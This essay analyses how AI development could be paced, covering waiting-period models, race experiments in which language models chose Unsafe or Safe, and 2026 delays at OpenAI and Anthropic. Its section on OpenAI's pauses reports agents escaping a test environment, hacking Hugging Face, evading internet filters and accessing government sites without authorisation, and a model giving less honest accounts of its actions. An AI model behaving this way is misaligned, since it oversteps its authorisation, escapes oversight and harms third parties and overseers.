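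Suppose building the next model takes six months with today's AI, and each new model doubles the speed of research. With no waiting period, the second model takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and so on. The developer finishes five models in 11.6 months. If nothing else slowed it down, it would build an unlimited number within a year.

With a 75-day wait, the developer has to start work on each new model with help from older ones. It finishes the fifth model after 15.8 months, about four months later than before. With Anthropic's own rule, a 14-day wait, it finishes after 12.6 months, a delay of less than one month.

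Neither wait stops the acceleration. Under the 75-day rule, the fifth model takes only five weeks to build, because the developer can use several powerful models whose waiting periods have ended. But researchers always have 75 days to study a model before the developer uses it to build another, and that may matter more than the four months. The agency's power to extend the wait would become important if researchers found something they didn't understand.

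Developers could also look for ways around the rule. A might declare an unfinished version complete to start the waiting period, keep training it during the wait, and then call the final version a minor update. The law would have to define what counts as a new model, and embedded evaluators would have to know when training had really ended.

Some critics think a slowdown is inadequate however the law defines it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Under a ban, developers would not have to guess when their rivals might resume development. But regulators would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent, preferably before a developer builds one.

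### Would the rules protect the companies already in front?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose pace its chief executive wants to set. This worry is reasonable because an equal slowdown can prolong the leader's advantage. If developer A is three months ahead of developer B and a law makes both go at half speed, B will need six months to reach A's present level, so A would have the better product for twice as long.

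A threshold would have the opposite effect. A would reach it first and have to stop until its safety measures were good enough, while B could keep going until it caught up. Anthropic's waiting period also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so if every company adopted the same rule, B wouldn't have to wait while catching up. In these respects, Amodei's proposals would slow the leader more than its nearest rival.

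Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for companies that can afford many lawyers would let established developers write those rules and shut everyone else out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to shut AI down.

Amodei answers the first complaint by saying that the law would apply only to the most advanced developers and exempt smaller companies. This helps a start-up only while it remains small. Suppose following the rules costs any developer at the frontier 5 a year. An established company that earns 100 would hardly notice, but a newcomer that earns 10 would lose half its income just as it began to compete with the others. To lighten this burden, licensed testers could charge in proportion to a company's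 revenue, or the government could pay for the tests.

The objection also comes from China. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay, quotes the newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports to China, so Chinese developers have little reason to see the plan as a mutual promise.

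Protecting established companies might make AI safer, because in Qi's model each additional developer makes it more tempting to release early. That is a poor reason to let a few companies write their own rules, but it means competition policy and safety policy can conflict.

### Can a compulsory delay make models worse?

Qi claims that a compulsory delay before release would lower the quality of AI models. In Qi's model, two firms' products become better and safer the longer the firms develop them, and the first firm to release takes more of the market.

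Suppose quality after t months is 1 − e^(−0.1t), and the whole market would be worth 100 if quality were perfect. The first firm to release gets 60% of the market and the second gets 40%, and both discount future income at 1% a month. A lone firm would release after 24 months, with quality at 91%. With a rival, the first release comes after 7.2 months, with quality at 51%.

Suppose a regulator imposes a three-month wait between announcing a model and releasing it, and firms must stop developing a model once they announce it. According to Qi, firms will announce three months earlier to keep the same release date, and quality will fall to 34%. If the wait is longer than 7.2 months, they will immediately announce whatever they have.

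This conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the payoffs in the paper. The wait postpones both firms' income by three months, which reduces every payoff by the same 3% and leaves the best choice unchanged. A firm that announced after 4.2 months would earn 19, but it would earn 28 by letting its rival go first and taking longer. The first firm should therefore still announce after 7.2 months and release three months later, with quality still at 51%. Firms would announce earlier if they could keep improving their models during the wait, but then quality wouldn't suffer.

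A compulsory delay can cause the damage Qi describes if something outside the firms' control fixes the release date. If a large customer will choose a supplier at month 10, a three-month wait forces each firm to stop development at month 7, and quality falls from 63% to 50%. A foreign rival that doesn't have to wait could create similar pressure.

The current proposals don't meet Qi's assumption that development stops at the announcement. Amodei's waiting period restricts what a developer may use a new model for, but the developer could keep making the model safer during that period. Compulsory testing comes closer, because a model that changes after its test may need to be tested again. But a developer also has to pass the test, which makes it a minimum standard, and in Qi's model a minimum standard can produce the best outcome for society.

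Qi warns that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a simple delay, and cites Europe's slow progress in writing technical standards for AI as an example. Amodei's thresholds could have the same effect. Qi also assumes that better models do less harm, whereas both November proposals are meant for models that may become more dangerous as they improve.

### What should developers reveal?

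If developer A promises to wait, developer B wants proof. But the proof may also reveal how close B is to catching up, and in one of the earlier models, states cut safety drastically when they learned that the race was close.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be close behind or far behind. If B is close, A gains 20 by skipping safety tests, because A becomes more likely to win. If B is far behind, A gains only 2. Either way, A loses 12 from the added danger. If A doesn't know where B is, the average gain from skipping the tests is 11, which is less than the loss, so A does the tests. If B reveals that it is close, A skips them.

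If A loses only 8 from the added danger, the result reverses. A always skips the tests when it doesn't know where B is, but only half the time when it does. So revealing capabilities helps if developers are already skipping tests and does harm if uncertainty keeps them careful.

OpenAI's perplexity figures show how far it has progressed. OpenAI argues that it now has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. It would help if every developer published such figures, and any shared threshold requires a common measure. But if the figures showed two developers almost level shortly before a decisive advance, each would have a stronger reason to rush.

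Evaluators could reveal less by confirming only that A had not started a training run since November, or that it had kept a new model away from research for the required time, without saying how capable the model was. B would learn that A had kept its promise but not how far ahead A was. This is harder if A promised to stop at a threshold, because everyone would learn what A had built from a report that it had stopped there. The evaluators could instead tell only the regulator, but then B would have to trust the regulator.

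## How do people and language models play games of waiting?

So far, developers A and B have worked out their best plan, but real people may not. Experimenters can test the theory by paying people to play these games. Because the experimenters set the costs and prizes, they can calculate what an equilibrium player would do and see how far people depart from it.

### Do people fight for too long?

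In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) ran contests with 282 people at the University of Mannheim. In the basic war of attrition, two players competed for 100 points, worth half a euro, and each paid by the second until one pressed a button to stop. Players knew their own cost per second but only the range of their opponent's, typically 2.2 to 4.4 points. Most people played 24 rounds.

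When costs are private, players don't need to randomise, because each can decide when to stop based on their own cost. In the typical range, someone who pays 3.3 points a second should stop after 18 seconds, and someone who pays 2.75 should stop after 42. People with higher costs did stop sooner, but on average players held out for about 18% less time than the equilibrium predicts, which means about 15 seconds instead of 18.

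This was unexpected, because in most earlier experiments with similar contests people had fought too hard. People who got a new opponent every round stopped just as early as those who met the same one six times in a row, the usual arrangement, so going easy on a repeat opponent doesn't seem to explain it. Risk aversion would make people stop sooner, but it should also affect players who fix their stopping time in advance, and they fell only 8% short, which could be chance. Practice made no significant difference. Hörisch and Kirchkamp don't know why people seem to give up sooner when they watch their costs mount.

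People came much closer to equilibrium in the experiment reported in *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010), which tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit. Two players each earned 100 points a second while they shared a market, and a player left alone earned 400. Each also paid a private cost per second, drawn from a range of 95 to 405 in some sessions and 40 to 460 in others. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second. Each person played 20 rounds and received a dollar for every 3,000 points earned in one randomly chosen round. Payments averaged about $15, including a fee for turning up.

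A player whose cost is 250 loses 150 a second while sharing the market, but would gain 150 a second alone, for 100 seconds on average. By the rule h = c/V, the player should leave once the rival's hazard rate of leaving falls to 150/15,000, or 1% a second. This happens after 30 seconds with the narrower range of costs, but after 23 with the wider range, because the rival is then more likely to have a cost below 100 and so no reason ever to leave.

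The median gap between actual and predicted leaving times was zero, and people left sooner when the range was wide. The player with the higher cost left first in 76% of contests and the other player in 18%, while the rest ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the player with the higher cost almost always left first. It made no difference whether the instructions described staying as a loss or as giving up income available elsewhere. A developer that holds back a finished model gives up income, and this result suggests that forgone sales would affect how long it waits about as much as bills would.

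These figures cover only the last ten rounds, when players already had some practice, and only rounds that lasted long enough for the predicted exit to happen. The paper reports 3,800 contests, but 190 people playing in pairs for 20 rounds make 1,900, so it seems to count each contest once for each player.

The two experiments got different results for how long people hold out, but both support the prediction that the player with higher costs gives way. Neither found that people hold out for too long.

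Players in both experiments had to guess their opponent's cost. When everyone knows who is weaker, backward induction predicts that the weaker side will give up at once, as B did when both developers knew its deadline. Oprea and colleagues mention a 2004 test of this prediction by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, in which three fully informed players waited for one of them to volunteer. The player who was predicted to volunteer immediately volunteered only 41% of the time. A developer may therefore wait a long time for a poorer rival to leave, even when both know which of them is poorer.

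### Fear of being beaten, and the last few seconds

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) studied investors competing for an opportunity that could expire at any moment and whose value moved at random but tended to rise. The first to invest received the current value minus a private cost, and the others got nothing. In a 2008 draft, the experimenters repeatedly matched 72 people at random, forming 600 groups of three, and compared them with people who faced the same choice alone.

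As the theory predicts, people invested at a much lower value when they had rivals, and the investor with the lowest cost usually moved first. Changing how the value moved affected when lone investors acted but had no significant effect on groups of three. The theory predicts this too, because an investor with rivals has to judge how soon they will move, rather than judging, as a lone investor would, how much further the value might rise. Suppose waiting is free and each of three investors has a cost that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 80. An investor with a cost of 50 then does best to act when the value reaches 60, however fast or unsteadily it gets there.

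This is good evidence for the basic logic of preemption, but the losers here got nothing, while AI developers that come second usually do fairly well.

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, found that agreements bunch in the last seconds before a deadline. Last-minute concessions can be part of an equilibrium, as in Damiano and colleagues' model of two firms choosing a common standard, so the bunching doesn't by itself show that bargainers wait too long. If two developers were negotiating a joint slowdown against a deadline, a lack of progress halfway through would be weak evidence of whether they would eventually agree.

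### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 online participants act as companies developing a technology. Participants played in pairs, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, so choosing Safe slightly delayed development. Each race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, giving an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

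Choosing Unsafe also earned a company more points each round. A company earned 2.4 points if it alone chose Unsafe and 2 if both did, compared with 1 if both chose Safe and 0.6 if it alone chose Safe. But at the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Companies that finished behind did not face this risk.

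If each company makes the same choice throughout a nine-round race, it can expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, always playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe is a stag hunt, in which Safe is better if the rival plays Safe too. But companies can also mix their choices. Against a rival that always plays Safe, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine wins the whole prize with a ninth of the maximum risk. Even when the maximum is 90%, this plan is worth 99, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. The maximum risk therefore does little to deter a player who takes just enough risk to get ahead.

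That may help explain the main result. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate test would choose Unsafe less often. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% treatment later.

In further analyses not planned in advance, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the estimated chance to about 65%. Falling behind mattered less than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, being half a step behind raised a 50% chance to only about 54%. This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe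 against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. So the experiment gives better evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless.

### How language models play the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sequences of play per model with 340 from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

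The paper also gives full-race results at each maximum risk for five of the models. The top row shows an evolutionary benchmark, a simulation in which players tend to copy whichever simple strategies earn the most:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary benchmark | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
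| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the five models followed the benchmark's sudden drop, and neither did people, who chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90% risk. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That matches the payoffs for two companies that expect each other to make the same choice. This expectation is reasonable for a model playing against its own copy, but real rivals can't rely on it.

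Players with similar averages can respond differently to their rivals. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano and people chose Unsafe about equally often, but the opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next and a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did. They also grouped all the sequences by similarity and found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two. Some difference in variety is to be expected, because the human data came from 340 different people who each played one race, while each model's data came from a single system playing repeatedly.

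The models' choices in this game also reflected their prompts more than any settled attitude to danger. In longer tests of seven models, five of them from the original group, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

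Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. No one has tested the seven models in the same way, so their Unsafe choices could be calculated risks or arithmetic mistakes.

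### What happens with more companies?

Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%.

But adding companies also changed the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns a third of a point per round when there are three companies, earns nothing when there are four, and loses 0.2 points when there are five. Each company's share of a tied prize also shrinks. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, the experiment can't separate the effect of extra rivals from the effect of lower payoffs.

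When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time while leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time while last. When the prompt called for a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies in front are often there because they took more risks. The same problem affects any attempt to learn from real AI developers whether being ahead makes a company more careful.

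### How much do these games say about AI developers?

The sums were tiny, which could bias the results in either direction. A board with billions at risk might calculate more carefully than a student playing for half a euro, but it might also find defeat harder to accept. Players also knew the prize, the range of costs and how the risk built up, and they could practise. The accurate timing in the exit experiment came after ten rounds of play, whereas a developer decides only once whether to leave the market, without knowing what winning is worth.

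The AI race leaves out most of the reasons for waiting. Companies can't pause, quit, make binding promises or learn to make Unsafe development less dangerous. If the winner suffers a setback, the rival doesn't get the prize, so a company gains nothing by waiting for a reckless competitor to fail.

A company that plays Unsafe also risks only its own earnings, so its setback never harms its rival. Models of shared disaster depend on such harm. This game excludes it, so the results can't show whether developers would hold back from a technology that threatened them all.

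Fernández Domingos and Han also didn't vary the competition, since every player had one rival and the same prize to win. They had no group that developed the technology alone, so their data can't show how many of the Unsafe choices were due to competition. The preemption experiment did include lone investors, so it is stronger evidence that rivalry itself shortens waiting, even though it was not about AI.

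## What have AI developers gained and lost by delaying?

AI developers held back models before they began to talk about pacing. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 but kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude did not reach the public until March 2023. Nobody knows whether caution lost Anthropic the fame that went to OpenAI. Anthropic was less than two years old, and an earlier launch might have attracted little notice.

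In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, rivals were hurrying out their own models and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei postponed the release anyway. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay probably did Anthropic little harm, though Amodei could not have known that when he ordered it.

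Developers did not link other delays to safety. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that November Amodei said only that it would arrive at some point, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Competition can also lead a developer to delay some products while speeding up others. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* reported that OpenAI was putting off other products as Google and Anthropic gained on it.

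### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. In August, it also paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

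OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger step on 18 August, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller ones continued so that researchers could test the new safeguards. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

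OpenAI's rivals did not immediately follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, and another outlet ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

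It is unclear from the timing whether OpenAI's delay led Anthropic to pause. Both companies were responding to the same alarming events that summer, and Anthropic might have paused even if OpenAI hadn't delayed.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Brockman later said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Ongoing safeguards may end up slowing OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If OpenAI's total computing power stayed the same, it could do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that work. Over a year, the loss would equal a two-month pause in the monitored work.

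In return, OpenAI got better-isolated research systems and much wider monitoring. OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If that is right, much of the protection already existed in July, and OpenAI needed the delay mainly to extend it to its research systems.

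The August work did not solve the problem. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got past OpenAI's internet filters during training on 20 September, more than three weeks after the largest run restarted. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had concluded by November that it should train frontier models with no live internet access.

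OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. In some tests it also gave less honest accounts of its actions than the previous version, and OpenAI set no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

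By delaying, OpenAI gave up the extra sales from an improved model, but it still had a recent one to sell because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. However, its lead was not large enough for it to delay comfortably. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 at launch on a widely used index of model intelligence, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

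### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

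Anthropic used the six-week pause to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay. If that research recovered two of the six weeks, Anthropic would lose about a third of a three-month lead instead of half.

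Google released a new model, Gemini 4 Neon, during the delay. But such models take months to train, so Google must have started well before it could have known that Anthropic would wait. Even if Anthropic had begun pretraining its next model in November, the model would not have been ready to compete with Neon. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will probably lose them later in 2027, when rivals' models may compete with an older Claude for six weeks longer than they otherwise would have.

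Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported, so investors did not seem worried. This is weak evidence that the delay helped the company, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen far below their first-day peak. Investors may have liked the new laws Amodei proposed in the same essay, or been reacting to something else.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

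A six-week delay uses up a smaller share of a longer lead. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. In his September essay, he argued that this lead limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. If the lead were seven months and Chinese developers kept their speed, American developers could work at half speed for 14 months before losing it.

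But Chinese developers might not keep up their speed, because some of their progress comes from American models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined this in December 2026. It starts with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, which makes the gap between the best models on each side about nine months.

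The next step is to estimate how large the gap would be if Chinese developers learned nothing from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, it calculates that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead.

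The institute then estimates that Chinese developers regain about 6.5 of the 13 months through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It bases this estimate partly on experiments that the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measured.

ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger. It calls following *drafting*, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work, hear about promising ideas, or steal a model. It can also wait for prices to fall. In ChinaTalk's example, two developers are identical except that one buys the same training data a few months later for a tenth of the price. It gets the same results and can spend the savings on something else.

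When followers advance partly by copying the leader, which is called drafting, a leader that slows down loses its lead more slowly. If American developers went at half speed and Chinese developers kept their old speed, the seven-month American lead would last 14 months. It would last 28 months if Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of their old speed because they had less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down by more than many people think without losing its lead, and perhaps without an agreement with China.

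Giving up computing power may also shorten the American lead by less than it seems. If American developers gave up half of theirs, they would still have eight times as much as their rivals, which by the institute's figures amounts to a lead of 9.75 months before distillation. If rivals continued to recover half of that through distillation, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 4.9. If they continued to recover 6.5 months, it would fall to 3.25.

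### Why holding back a release may cost less

A release delay lets the leader go on improving its models while the follower has nothing new to copy. Suppose developer A normally releases a model two months after finishing it, and developer B, which releases immediately, is seven months behind A's released models. B is then nine months behind A's best model. The table shows the gaps after A delays either its releases or its development by three months:

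| What happens | Gap between best models | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 9 months | 7 months |
| A delays releases, and B keeps its speed | 9 months | 4 months |
| A delays releases, and B loses three months of progress | 12 months | 7 months |
| A delays development, and B keeps its speed | 6 months | 4 months |
| A delays development, and B works at half speed meanwhile | 7.5 months | 5.5 months |

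If B keeps its speed, customers see the same four-month gap whichever delay A chooses. But after a release delay, A is still nine months ahead internally and can use its unreleased models to help build new ones. If B depends completely on copying A's released models, a release delay increases A's internal lead. ChinaTalk expects a release delay to preserve the gap between the best models, and perhaps widen it. It expects limits on computing power or on automated research to remove a substantial part of that gap.

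How much a release delay protects A depends on how much competitors can learn from its released models. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax collected about 13 million of these in a campaign focused on programming. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone harvesting their answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested by 90–99%.

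If these defences work, delaying a release does less to protect a developer's lead, because rivals learn less from a released model. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Programming ability is also hard to protect, since a customer can see which files a model edits and which tests it runs even if its reasoning is hidden. A rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

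Delaying a release looks much less attractive when the competitor is another American developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have large amounts of computing power, so they presumably have less need to copy each other. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of a domestic rival, B, and holds back a finished model for four months. B will finish a comparable model and can sell it for a month before A releases its own. ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American developers lost by delaying would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, but much of it could go to another American company. A developer that delays could therefore lose much of its advantage at home even if the United States keeps its full lead over China.

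### How far can we trust these estimates?

The estimates of seven and 6.5 months agree less well once hidden models are counted. If Chinese developers are really nine months behind, and computing power alone would put them 13 months behind, drafting recovers only four months. If drafting instead recovers at least 6.5 months, as ChinaTalk believes, they would be at least 15.5 months behind without it. Computing power would explain only 13 of those months, so something else, such as better research methods, would have to explain the rest.

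ChinaTalk argues that American developers probably have an edge in methods, because they can run more experiments and are likely to have the best researchers. It rejects the view that Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips by being more inventive, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that developers with little computing power have no particular reason to find better methods first. Still, nobody has measured this edge well enough to show that it is worth two or three months.

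The answer also depends heavily on how much more computing power American developers have than Chinese developers. If they had only eight times as much, their expected lead would be 9.75 months. Subtracting the seven-month gap would leave less than three months for drafting. If they had 32 times as much, more than nine months would be left. Chips are hard to count because Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad and some get smuggled American chips.

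ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation useful but scarce, and a multi-year average may not apply to the next delay. The benefit may also vary by task. Chinese developers seem to have copied American models most in programming, where they are also closest to the frontier. The gap could therefore be smallest in a particularly important skill, since programming ability helps AI developers build better models.

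Even when two models have both been released, which one is ahead can depend on the test. GPT-6 Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, but it scored 100% on one test of exploiting security flaws, where OpenAI's previous model had scored 78.5%. Measuring a developer's lead as a single number of months or points can leave out the one ability that makes a new model dangerous or valuable.

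### Can outsiders tell a safety pause from a commercial retreat?

Developers also have commercial reasons to slow down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) says cynics might suggest that developers paused in August to shut out competitors, control their spending before selling shares to the public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. He also thinks the developers may simply be alarmed by what their models can do. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an essay republished by EconoTimes (2026), adds that a pause could delay stricter laws, give developers time to earn back their spending, or provide a convenient explanation for slowing progress.

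Some of these explanations fit the facts badly. OpenAI did run short of computing power, and in September it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But Siddiqui attributes the shortage to heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI released only after the August pause, so the shortage could not have caused that pause. It may have made OpenAI more willing to consider another one.

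Saving money doesn't explain OpenAI's August pause well either. If the company had paused mainly to cut costs, it would probably have kept its largest training run on hold for longest. Instead it restarted that run and held back some smaller experiments. It had also given safety research priority when moving work to its new, more secure systems. These facts come from OpenAI, and outsiders could not check them.

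Stalled progress is an unlikely motive for Anthropic's delay, since METR had found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company gives up more by waiting six weeks when its research is speeding up. But Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late for the news to reduce the amount it raised. Amodei's decision to postpone Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while the company was still closing a funding round, is better evidence that he was prepared to lose money for safety.

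OpenAI's postponed listing is harder to interpret. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman put off the listing beyond 2026 because OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A company that was slowing down only to impress new shareholders would have had little reason to postpone its listing. But OpenAI was having trouble raising money by December, so it may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

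In September, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get regulations that protect them from competitors. Both companies later announced voluntary delays. The delays count in their favour, but a company that hoped to shape a law worth billions might also accept a delay of a few weeks to look sincere.

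A developer's announcement that it is delaying for safety is weak evidence of its motive, because almost any developer would give the same reason. Suppose an observer thinks a delay is equally likely to be motivated by safety or money, and that a developer would cite safety 95% of the time if its motive were safety and 80% of the time if its motive were money. When the developer cites safety, the observer's estimate that safety is the real motive should rise only from 50% to 54%. If the developer then moves 100 engineers to safety work, and a developer motivated by safety is three times as likely to do that as one motivated by money, the estimate should rise to 78%.

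Better evidence would come from things that a developer with the wrong motive would find costly to imitate:

| What an evaluator could check | If safety is the main reason | If money is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which work stops | The most dangerous | The most expensive or least promising |
| Where staff and chips go | Safety and security work | Paying customers, or unused |
| When work resumes | When the model passes tests set beforehand | When funds, chips or sales improve |
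| What the company expected to lose | A substantial amount | Little or nothing |

The last row requires internal forecasts from before the delay, which embedded evaluators could see but the public usually can't. They might find, for example, that a training run was already two months late because a data centre wasn't ready. The developer could present that unavoidable delay as a choice. This is a realistic possibility, because models can be delayed without any declared safety problem, as Opus 3.5 was.

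Developers probably have both motives for many delays. A developer might be worried about a model and also relieved to free some chips for its customers. The safety work is equally useful in either case, but a rival deciding whether to wait too needs to know what the developer would do if it had more to lose by waiting. If the developer lost little by pausing last time because it was short of chips, that pause is weak evidence that it would pause again once it had plenty.

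### Why a single delay proves little

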